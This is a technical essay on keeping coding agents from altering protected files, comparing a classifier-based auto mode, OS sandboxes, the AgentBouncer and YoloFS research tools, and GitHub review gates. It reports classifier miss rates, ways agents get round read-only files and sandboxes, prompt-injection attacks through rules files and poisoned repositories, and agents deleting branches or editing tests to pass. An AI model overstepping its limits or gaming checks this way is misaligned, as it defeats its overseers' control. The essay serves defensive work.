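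Hyrax also describes a more telling test, in which people and a classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The people blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, known as approval fatigue, accounts for only part of the failure, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they could not tell what a line of shell code would do. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Users can also reject a plan simply because they want something else, but a plan in plain English does seem easier to judge than a shell command.

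In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, which is a second language model, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it in August 2026 as the default on four of the company's plans. From version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. One aim is to catch overeager actions. Anthropic's internal log of these includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git server, and another that tried to alter the structure of a production database.

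The classifier works in two stages, as BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains. A fast filter looks at each action and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check, which reasons about the action, then looks only at what the filter flagged. gu-log (2026) reproduces the error rates that Anthropic published:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
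|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only clear actions that the filter has flagged. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly caught. Anthropic has accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the uncertainty is large, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The figures may also be out of date. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial reference site, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in spring 2026, whereas Anthropic's current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

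BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test. The testers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and examined 253 actions, which Claude Opus judged and people then verified. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to its classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it reviewed.

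BestHub says that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. That seems right, and the stress test is more relevant to protecting part of a codebase, because files like `src/invoice.py` and `src/rates.py` are also next to each other. A classifier that stops an agent from wiping a database may still allow a one-line change to a tax function.

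That change will usually not reach the classifier. Auto mode approves edits in the working directory without review, unless they touch a protected path. An edit to `tests/test_invoice.py` therefore goes through if no rule mentions it, according to the order of checks that Anthropic documents. The classifier does review most shell commands. Claude Code sends it the user's messages, most tool calls and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, but removes tool results so that hostile text in a file can't influence the verdict. This also removes the marker comment above `tax_rate()`, which reaches the model as the result of a file read. A limit in `CLAUDE.md` does reach the classifier, and so does one that the user states in the conversation, until compaction removes that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

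Madatha argues that a component whose behaviour varies from run to run can't be a trustworthy control on another such component, so the checks should be ordinary code. This is a good argument for using a deny rule wherever one can express the limit. It is less convincing for the remaining cases, because the usual alternative there is a person, who isn't deterministic either. Madatha's own system sends its hardest cases to human reviewers. Where a rule can't express the limit, the choice between a classifier and a person depends on how often each is wrong and whether the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. The published error rates don't measure how much those mistakes overlap.

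### Rules that are broader than the task

A user who is tired of prompts can also write broader allow rules. If a rule allows every command that starts with the name of a tool for running other programs, it approves any program the tool is given to run. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules of this kind while it is on, because commands that match them would otherwise skip the classifier.

Many projects may declare no permissions at all. Madatha searched 10,008 public repositories and found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared with a third of the files that configure GitHub's automated workflows. He calls the figure indicative because his search tool was fragile. The search would also have missed rules that developers keep in their personal settings outside the repository.

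Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, propose a way to find out whether a permission is broader than the task needs. They applied it to the access that rules files such as `AGENTS.md` tell an agent to use, not to the harness's own permission rules. In their example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and the rules file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox with all three, then runs it again from the start with one removed, and repeats this for each permission. If $Y$ is the result with everything allowed, $Y^{-p}$ the result without permission $p$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of operations that a sandbox configuration allows, then

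$$\text{Unnecessary}(p) \iff \text{Pass}(Y) \ \wedge \ \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \ \wedge \ \mathcal{A}(C^{-p}) \subsetneq \mathcal{A}(C)$$

where $C$ and $C^{-p}$ are the two configurations. In words, the work passes its tests both with and without the permission, and removing the permission really did take some access away. The last condition is there because permissions overlap. Removing access to one file proves nothing if the agent can still read the whole directory.

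Aletheia flagged all 314 rules files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took about 44 seconds and cost about 22 cents on average. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because every file was tested with the same model on the same small renaming task. A rename needs so little access that almost any extra request will look unnecessary. For example, this test would flag permission to publish a package, even though an agent needs that permission to release one.

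The method could also trim a user's own allow list, although Shi and colleagues didn't try that. If an agent can fix the invoice bug without permission to install packages, the user can drop that permission for this task. The user would need some care when removing several permissions, because the test considers only one at a time. For example, an agent with two editing tools can still fix the bug if it loses either one, but not if it loses both.

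## The case for limits set by the operating system

A permission rule for the shell has to work from a command's text, because the harness takes no part in what the command then does to files. The operating system does take part, because a program has to go through the kernel, the operating system's central program, to open, change, rename or delete a file. The program's requests to the kernel are called system calls. The edit tool, the code formatter and the test runner all make them, and so does the code in `src/invoice.py` when a test runs it. People who favor setting the limit in the operating system argue that no other single check covers every write to the user's disk.

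The kernel does well on two of Anderson's three requirements. It handles every access to a file, and an agent that runs as an ordinary user can't rewrite it. But Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many for anyone to test completely, so the case for operating system limits depends on trusting the kernel without a full check.

### Why a read-only file isn't enough

On Linux and macOS, every file has an owner and permission bits that determine who may read, write or run it. The obvious way to protect `tests/test_invoice.py` is to clear its write bits, as donttouch does, so that attempts to write to the file fail.

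Making a test file read-only is weak protection, because the agent's account usually owns the file and can make it writable again. Often the agent doesn't need to, because any account that can write to `tests/` can delete a read-only test and create a new file with the same name. Deleting a file changes the list of names in its directory, not the file's contents, so the kernel checks the permissions on the directory and ignores those on the file.

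Many ordinary programs save a file by writing a complete new copy and renaming it over the old one, so that a crash can't leave half a file behind. A tool that saves files this way can replace a read-only test without any error message.

File permissions become a real barrier once a different account owns the tests, because the agent's account can then read and run them but not change them. The other account has to own `tests/` as well as the files inside it. The project directory also needs some protection, because an account that can write there can rename `tests/` and create another. Codex uses separate accounts on Windows. According to OpenAI, its strongest sandbox there can run commands as dedicated users with fewer privileges. Separate ownership is awkward for files that the developer also edits, because the developer would have to switch accounts to change a test, and Git would fail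 when it tried to update one.

### Read-only mounts and the invoice task

A mount attaches a tree of files at some place in the file system, as when someone plugs in a USB drive. A bind mount attaches a directory or file that is already on the disk, and it can be read-only. A write through a read-only mount fails even for the file's owner, and so does an attempt to change the permission bits.

A read-only mount that applied to the whole computer would also stop the user from writing to `tests/`. Linux avoids this with mount namespaces. Each namespace has its own set of mounts, so `tests/` can be read-only for the agent's processes while the user's editor, in another namespace, can still write to it.

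Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets this up. Its command is `bwrap`, and the manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*, explains that it creates a new and completely empty namespace, fills it with the mounts listed on the command line, and runs a program inside. For the invoice task, the command could look like this, with the project in `/work/billing`:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --bind    /work/billing              /work/billing \
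  --ro-bind /work/billing/tests        /work/billing/tests \
  --ro-bind /work/billing/src/rates.py /work/billing/src/rates.py \
  --ro-bind /work/billing/.git         /work/billing/.git \
  --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  pytest
```

The first mount makes the whole disk visible and read-only. The second makes the project writable, and the next three make the tests, the rates file and Git's directory read-only again. The line before `pytest` supplies the device files and the empty temporary directory that most programs expect.

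| After this step | `src/invoice.py` | `tests/`, `src/rates.py`, `.git` | Rest of the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount everything read-only | Read | Read | Read |
| Reopen the project | Write | Write | Read |
| Close the protected paths | Write | Read | Read |

The order matters because `bwrap` applies these options in sequence, and each mount covers whatever was at that path before. If the line that reopens the project came after the three that close parts of it, its mount would cover theirs, and the tests would be writable again. This would not produce an error, but trying to write to `tests/` before relying on the setup would reveal the mistake.

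Leaving the project closed and reopening only `src/invoice.py` would be stricter. But then the agent couldn't create a scratch file next to it, and any program that saves by replacing the file would fail, because the kernel won't replace a file that has a mount on it. For the same reason, such a program can't replace `src/rates.py` in the example, even though `src/` is writable. Reopening a directory and then closing parts of it causes fewer failures, but the user has to remember every part that should be closed. Protecting the CI file, for example, takes another line for `.github`.

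A new process gets the same mount namespace as the process that started it. This closes the gap that permission rules leave for shell commands. `pytest` runs inside the namespace, and so do the invoice code it imports and any program that code starts. If the agent runs the formatter over all of `src/`, the formatter can rewrite `src/invoice.py` but gets an error when it tries to write to `src/rates.py`.

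A process might still try to gain the privileges it needs to change the mounts. Processes traditionally escaped older kinds of confinement through setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. Bubblewrap turns off setuid for everything inside the sandbox. It also has an option to stop a process from creating more user namespaces, which the process could otherwise use to rearrange its own mounts.

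Bubblewrap's developers describe it as a tool for building sandboxes rather than a finished sandbox, because the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. The command above doesn't block network access or stop the tests from reading the user's private keys. Like other path-based controls, a mount can't protect `tax_rate()` alone, but the user could move the function into its own file and protect that.

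Some test suites write into their own directory, for example to record expected output, and would fail if it were read-only. For these, `bwrap` can mount a temporary overlay, which reads from the real directory but keeps writes in memory and discards them when the sandbox closes. The agent could still change a test inside the sandbox to make it pass, but the original would be unchanged, so somebody would need to run the original tests before relying on the result.

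### Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt, containers and virtual machines

Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts later, without administrator rights. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses it to limit which directories a process can read or write, which network ports it can use, and how it can communicate with other processes. Landlock checks each access against a set of rules and leaves the mounts as they are. In its basic form, a rule grants access to a directory and everything below it, so to allow access to a whole project except `tests/`, the program has to grant each of the other directories separately. Codex has Landlock as a fallback for computers where bubblewrap can't run properly, and OpenAI notes that Codex refuses mixed read and write policies that the available method can't support.

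Seccomp, also part of Linux, filters system calls by type. For example, a filter can stop a process from opening network connections or changing mounts. It can't protect one file and leave another open, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself. Sandboxes use seccomp to block ways out that don't involve file permissions. The manual page from Arch Linux describes a flaw that let a sandboxed program send keystrokes to the user's terminal, which could then run them as commands outside the sandbox. A seccomp filter can block the system call involved.

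Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, enforces a profile of rules that specify operations, such as writing a file, and the paths they apply to. It can therefore block writes to `tests/` inside an otherwise writable project without any mounts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands on a Mac under a Seatbelt profile that matches the selected sandbox mode.

A container, such as one run by Docker, combines namespaces and seccomp with limits on memory and processor use, and adds a packaged set of files called an image. Processes inside the container use the image's files instead of the user's disk. But the agent needs access to the code, and if the user mounts the whole repository as writable, the container protects the rest of the computer but not the tests, which need a read-only mount here too. OpenAI also warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own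 sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let a process escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get out of the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, when hostile users share one computer. For the invoice task, though, a microVM adds little protection, because the files at risk are inside the virtual machine with the agent.

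### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

Both agents use these mechanisms for shell commands, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but their defaults differ. These are the local defaults that the two companies documented in May 2026:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | Yes | No, the user runs `/sandbox` |
| Writable | The working directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp` | The working directory |
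| Read-only inside the working directory | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Paths that the user's settings deny |
| Network | Off | Only domains that the user has approved |
| Built-in edit tool | Within the same limits | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run ordinary commands inside the working directory and any writable roots the user adds. Danger-full-access mode removes the limits on files and the network. Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for others, presumably because Git makes a bad edit easy to undo.

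Making the `.git` directory read-only also prevents an agent in Codex's workspace-write mode from committing without approval, because a commit writes to `.git`. With the network off, the agent needs approval to push as well. The same sandbox therefore limits file edits, commits and pushes, the three ways an agent changes a codebase.

The boundary is around the project, however, and the tests are inside it. By default, Codex can change `tests/test_invoice.py` and `src/rates.py` without asking. To close them, the user can write a permission profile, a feature that OpenAI still labels as beta. A profile for the invoice task might be:

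```toml
default_permissions = "invoice-fix"

[permissions.invoice-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.invoice-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests" = "read"
".github" = "read"
"src" = "read"
"src/invoice.py" = "write"
```

The profile starts from the standard workspace rules. Narrower rules override broader ones, so the last line reopens one file in a directory that the line above it closes. Claude Code's deny rules can't make this kind of exception. If two rules name the same path, `deny` beats `write` and `write` beats `read`. Codex rejects a write rule that the computer's sandbox can't enforce, so a profile that works on one system may need changes on another.

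If any active configuration file still contains `sandbox_mode`, a setting from before profiles existed, or the user passes the older `--sandbox` option, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the profile. The agent can then write to the tests even though the profile marks them as read-only.

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains. The `denyWrite` setting stops those commands from writing to paths the user lists, but it doesn't apply to the edit tool. A deny rule such as `Edit(/tests/**)` covers both, because Claude Code also adds the paths in such rules to the sandbox's list. The kernel then stops the formatter and the test runner from writing to those paths too.

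Paths also work differently in the two settings. `/tests` means the project's `tests` directory in a permission rule, but in `denyWrite` it means a directory at the top of the disk, which probably doesn't exist. A user who copies `/tests` from a permission rule into `denyWrite` may therefore protect nothing. The correct form in `denyWrite` is `./tests`.

If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. The model can also rerun a failed command outside the sandbox if the command passes the normal permission checks, unless the user has disabled this in another setting. A team that relies on the sandbox to protect its tests should change both defaults.

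### Fewer questions for the user

A boundary enforced by the kernel also reduces the number of permission prompts, because the harness no longer has to ask about each command that stays inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The post gives no sample size or method, and the users worked for the company that built the tool. Still, one would expect a large drop, since most of an agent's commands are routine and stay inside the project. If people do approve nearly every prompt, as the figures on approval fatigue suggest, the prompts that the sandbox removes were providing little protection.

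Removing permission prompts gives the user less control over changes inside the working directory. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, shell commands run without a prompt even if the user has set Claude Code to ask before every edit. A user in Manual mode who turns on the sandbox is therefore asked before the edit tool changes `src/rates.py`, but not before a script does. According to Anthropic, ask rules also stop applying to commands that run inside the sandbox, so a rule that requires approval for `git push` may do nothing if the user has already approved the Git server's domain. Deny rules still apply. The sandbox makes writes outside the project much harder but can make writes inside it easier, so it is a poor choice for someone whose main worry is the tests.

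Both companies also run their agents on their own servers, where they control the whole environment. In Claude Code on the web, the sandbox never contains the user's Git credentials. Anthropic says a separate program outside the sandbox holds them and checks each push, for instance to confirm that it goes only to the configured branch. OpenAI says Codex's cloud version splits each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any stored secrets to install packages. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access.

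### Tightening the limits during a run

A sandbox's policy normally stays fixed while a program runs, but the access the program needs can change. For example, installing packages requires network access and write access to the directory where they go, but running the tests afterwards requires neither. Codex's cloud deals with this problem by separating setup from work.

Sandlock, the tool that Wang and Zheng built, can tighten the policy while a program is running. Rules known before the program starts, such as which directories are writable, go to Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces them alone. When a decision depends on what the program does, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The developer can give the supervisor a short function that reacts to events. In the billing repository, once the test runner starts, that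 function could cut off the network and block access to another directory for the rest of the run.

The function may check a program's name to detect that a new phase has begun, but Wang and Zheng warn against using the name as a barrier, because hostile code can rename a program or reimplement it. The supervisor also can't reliably check a file's path, because the path is in the sandboxed program's own memory and the kernel reads that memory again after the supervisor approves a call. Another thread could change the path in between. Sandlock therefore leaves path decisions to Landlock, where the kernel makes the check itself, and the function can only add restrictions to Landlock's policy.

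Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the user commits or discards them. For instance, a dry run of the formatter would show that it was about to rewrite `src/rates.py`.

Speed is one of the main arguments for a tool like Sandlock, since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. On Wang and Zheng's test machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and running a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. A database server handled as many requests in Sandlock as it did without a sandbox, but only about 76% as many in Docker. The start-up difference matters less if the harness keeps one container open for the whole session instead of starting a new one for each command.

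The evidence that Sandlock protects anything is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as a write outside the permitted directories and a connection to a host that wasn't on the list, and all ten results matched the policy. Wang works for the company that develops the tool, and the paper describes the evaluation as preliminary. The checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but they didn't involve an agent or test whether Sandlock can contain code that tries to escape. `pytest` and several other common tools did run in Sandlock without changes once they had access to their temporary directories.

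### A model that rules on system calls

Sandlock's developer still has to write the policy. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, have a language model make the decisions that no fixed rule covers. Seccomp pauses each system call that involves files, programs, processes or the network, and AgentBouncer turns it into a request with three parts: the operation, the thing it affects and, for files, whether it reads or writes. AgentBouncer then looks for an answer in this order:

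1. a decision that the model has already made on the same request during this task;
2. a preset profile of 60 rules that allow common, harmless requests, such as reading the system's shared libraries;
3. an earlier decision that the model extended to a whole directory;
4. the model itself, which gets the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It should deny anything unsafe, however useful, and require more confidence that a request is safe when the need for it is less obvious. It would allow adding a line to the shell's start-up file if the user had asked for a change to the shell's settings, but not if the task was to update a README. When AgentBouncer denies a call, the program gets an ordinary permission error and the agent gets a note explaining it.

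In practice the model makes very few of the decisions. An average task produced 28,167 decisions. The preset profile settled 96.69% of them and stored decisions settled another 3.28%, leaving an average of 7.8 for the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every decision to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. AgentBouncer instead raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and added about a third of a cent per task.

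The evaluation of AgentBouncer used 85 attack goals, such as deleting system files or stealing credentials, and delivered each one in four ways. During the attacks, the agent was working on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests. Of the 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded without a defence and 10.59% succeeded with AgentBouncer. Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer were partial steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing with it.

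The comparison with other defences is the best evidence here for watching system calls instead of tool calls. In one case, the agent called a tool that checked a patch as described but also deleted a system file. The record of tool calls showed only a successful check. In another case, harmful code in the repository ran when the agent ran the tests.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded: malicious tool | Attacks that succeeded: poisoned repository | Tasks solved with no attack |
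|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 71.47% |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | 89.41% | 20.00% | 63.53% |
| A model comparing tool calls with a plan | 100% | 100% | 67.06% |
| A safety classifier on tool calls | 12.94% | 17.65% | 1.18% |
| A monitor that kills a process after a harmful event | 50.59% | 42.35% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.06% | 7.06% | 72.94% |

The classifier did well against attacks only because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The fixed rules stopped most of the poisoned repositories by blocking Python entirely. The monitor observed events in the operating system but acted after they had happened, and in 24 of the 340 attacks the full damage occurred even though the monitor killed the process. An enforced limit has to stop a system call before the kernel carries it out, as AgentBouncer and a read-only mount both do.

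Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer with the model switched off, so that it denied everything outside the preset profile. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. They take this as a sign that fixed policies don't work for open-ended tasks. The test was harsh on fixed policies, though, because the preset profile didn't let the agent write to the repository at all. A fixed policy like Codex's workspace-write mode would have let the agent edit the repository, but the comparison didn't include a sandbox of that kind.

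AgentBouncer is more a promising idea than a tested way to protect part of a codebase. Joos and Pradel exclude poor code changes from its aims, so it doesn't try to stop a wrong edit to `tax_rate()`. It uses a model separate from the working agent. That model doesn't receive the text that a program writes to a file, and once it allows a write to `src/rates.py`, later writes to that file aren't checked again until the task ends. But it does receive the user's request. If the request says to edit only `src/invoice.py`, the model could apply that limit to every program the agent starts, including the formatter, though Joos and Pradel didn't test whether it would.

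## The case for checking the change before it is accepted

A sandbox must allow or refuse each write as it happens, before anyone has seen the finished work. Another approach is to let the agent write freely in a copy of the codebase and check the finished change before it leaves that copy. If the agent edits `tests/test_invoice.py` in its copy, the real test stays the same until somebody accepts the edit.

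Checking the finished change works regardless of how the agent made it. A diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions, shows a change to `tax_rate()` whether it came from the edit tool, the formatter or code that ran during a test. The agent also has more freedom to make temporary edits. It can add a line to a test to print more detail, find the bug and remove the line again, which a read-only mount would prevent.

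### Holding changes back

Git already does part of this. An agent can work on its own branch, a separate line of commits, and the user can compare it with the main branch before merging. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out gaps in Git's protection. Git doesn't record files outside the repository or files that the user has told it to ignore, and those often contain secrets. It also stores its history in `.git`, an ordinary directory that an agent can delete or overwrite.

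A separate clone protects the user's own copy as long as a sandbox or something similar keeps the agent inside it. A worktree, Git's lighter way of making a second working directory, shares its history with the original, so damage to that history affects both.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm where recoverability was known, 40% involved permanent loss. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. People are more likely to report disasters, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest that users shouldn't count on the agent to notice the damage.

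YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk and stages every change, holding it back until the user accepts it. For example, if the agent runs the formatter over all of `src/`, YoloFS stages the resulting edits.

1. The formatter opens `src/rates.py` for writing. YoloFS copies the file to a private store and sends the writes to the copy.
2. YoloFS records that, for the agent, the path `src/rates.py` now leads to the copy. The user's editor still opens the original.
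3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts them, discards them or leaves them staged.

The agent can't accept its own changes, because YoloFS refuses that request from any process that sees the disk through YoloFS.

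Snapshots are cheap because YoloFS doesn't copy the project each time. It adds a marker to a log of changes. When a program next opens a staged file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one:

| Event | `src/rates.py` as the agent sees it | `src/rates.py` on the user's disk |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Original | Original |
| The formatter rewrites it, then YoloFS takes a snapshot | Copy 1 | Original |
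| The agent edits `tax_rate()` | Copy 2 | Original |
| The agent returns to the snapshot | Copy 1 | Original |
| The user accepts the changes | Copy 1 | Copy 1 |

Copy 2 stays in the store, so the user can still see what the agent tried, and the agent can go back to it if returning to the snapshot was a mistake.

Staging can't undo a read, such as an agent seeing a password. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens files in places such as the home directory. The user's answer applies to a path, whichever command accesses it, and the user can save that answer as a lasting rule. A rule can also make a path read-only, so a user could block writes to `tests/` from the start.

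### What happened when agents saw their own side effects

Zhong and colleagues built 11 tiny projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. One project's linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, deleted source files. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could have read before running them, while others were compiled programs with no source code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, did each task with and without YoloFS, and nobody told it to look for damage.

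Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user before running the command in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11. In the formatter task, for example, it saw that two documentation files were missing, returned to the earlier snapshot, and only then read the script.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original directory, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. An installer overwrote the project's settings, and a repair program reset two configuration files. YoloFS still had all these changes staged, so the user could have rejected them.

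These three cases are the most like the invoice task, because the damage looked like part of the job. An agent that changes `tax_rate()` to make a test pass will not treat `src/rates.py` in the list of changed files as a mistake. YoloFS would hold the edit for review, but the user would have to spot the problem. The experiment didn't measure how often users do, because it counted any change still waiting for review as correctable.

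A second experiment tested whether YoloFS interrupts the user less. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or deleting a directory, inside or outside the project.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Interruptions per task inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
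| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

A script played the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The count covers only the moments when the agent had to wait for an answer. It leaves out the review at the end, so some of the saving is work that the user does later. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely without staging, because its sandbox lets it write anywhere in the project. YoloFS adds the chance to reject an edit inside the project afterwards.

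The slowdown seems small. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel and applying a series of changes to it, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to accept more than 100,000 files at the end.

### Gates on the shared repository

YoloFS controls what reaches one computer's disk. When a team shares code, the server hosting the repository can check each change before it joins the main branch. The details below are for GitHub.

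An administrator can make the main branch a protected branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the administrator can then require every change to arrive as a pull request (a proposal to merge one branch into another) and set conditions for merging it. Common conditions are an approving review and a passing status check (a result that a CI server or another program reports to GitHub).

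Code owners make the review depend on which files changed. A file called `CODEOWNERS` lists paths and the people or teams responsible for them. For the billing repository, it could contain:

```
/tests/         @acme/billing-leads
/src/rates.py   @acme/billing-leads
/.github/       @acme/billing-leads
```

If the administrator also requires approval from code owners, a pull request that changes only `src/invoice.py` needs an ordinary review, while one that touches the tests needs a billing lead. GitHub's *About code owners* says that GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the branch that would receive the change, so an agent can't remove the owner of `tests/` in the same pull request that edits a test. The third line gives `.github` an owner because `CODEOWNERS` itself belongs there, and an earlier pull request could otherwise change the list. A typing error can also quietly leave a path unprotected,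 because GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist.

A path restriction on pushes is stricter, because GitHub rejects any push whose commits change a listed path. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the restriction applies to pushes to every branch and to all forks, which are other people's copies of the repository on GitHub. A reviewer can't approve the change afterwards because it never reaches the repository, so somebody with permission to bypass the rule has to push it. The restriction suits the CI file, which rarely changes, better than the tests, which developers often update along with the code.

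Since August 2026, GitHub's push rules can exempt particular paths from a restriction, according to *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). A team could therefore block changes to `tests/` but leave one directory in it open. Public projects still can't use these rules, because GitHub limits them to private and internal repositories on its paid Team plan (*Available rules for rulesets*).

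Some of GitHub's defaults matter more when an agent pushes code. By default, branch protection doesn't apply to administrators, so an agent that pushes with an administrator's credentials is also exempt. The agent should therefore have its own account with fewer rights. Anyone who can write to the repository can also set the result of a status check, unless an administrator ties the check to one app. GitHub also accepts a skipped check as well as a successful one, which is another reason to give the CI file an owner.

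GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents as automated jobs, goes further and gives the agent no permission to push. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent runs with read-only access and requests actions, which a separate job with its own permissions carries out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that, for code, the system exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that describes the changes. The separate job then applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request.

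By default, that job rejects a patch that touches `CODEOWNERS`, agent instruction files, dependency lists, or any top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. It also rejects patches that change more than 100 files. The built-in list doesn't include `tests/` or `src/rates.py`, so those still need code owners. Pull requests made this way don't start CI unless the team sets that up.

### Why the check should run on a server

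Git's own hooks can run similar checks on the developer's machine, for instance just before a commit. A local hook is useful against mistakes because it alerts the agent within seconds, whereas a server may reject the forbidden change only after an hour of work that depends on it.

But the local hooks are in `.git`, where an agent running under the user's account can usually edit them. Git's documentation says that cloning a repository doesn't copy them, so a fresh clone starts with no checks. It recommends enforcing policies on the server. In Anderson's terms, a local hook is open to tampering, and Git doesn't always invoke it.

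If the check runs on a server, the agent can only submit commits and has no access to the program that examines them. Git runs the server's `update` hook when a push tries to change a branch, and Git's reference documentation mentions using it for finer access control than file-system groups allow. The hook can read the submitted files, so it can check one function as easily as a whole file.

The server loses this advantage if it reads the CI file from the submitted branch, because the agent can edit that file and so change the check. The server should use the main branch's CI file and restore the tests from main before running them.

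### Protecting part of a file

Code owners and push rules work on paths, as mounts do, so they can't cover `tax_rate()` without covering the rest of its file. Programmers had this problem well before coding agents, because code generators often have to write to files that people also edit.

Some code editors solved this problem with guarded blocks. NetBeans, an editor used mainly for Java, has a visual designer for windows and buttons, which puts the code it generates between special comments. NetBeans shades those lines and ignores typing in them. This protection exists only in NetBeans, so the same lines can be edited as ordinary text in any other editor.

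Code generators often need the opposite, a region that protects a person's work from the tool. Facebook's *Writing code that writes code with Hack Codegen* describes a library that generates files in Hack, the company's programming language. A programmer can write code between two comments that mark a "manual section". When the generator next rewrites the file, it finds the section by its identifier and puts the programmer's code back. `tax_rate()` needs similar protection, but an agent has no step like the generator's for preserving the section.

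Facebook also wanted to stop people from editing the generated parts. It considered a warning comment but worried that engineers might overlook it. So the library writes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, in the header. A later check recomputes the hash, and a mismatch means somebody has edited the generated parts by hand. The hash leaves out the manual sections, so people can edit those freely. For `tax_rate()`, the check should instead cover only the marked function.

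### Checking `tax_rate()` with a hash

A server could run this check on every pull request:

```
check_region(file, name, stored_hash):
    found = all functions called name in file
    if there isn't exactly one:       reject
    text = the function's source, with line endings normalised
    if sha256(text) != stored_hash:   reject
    otherwise:                        accept
```

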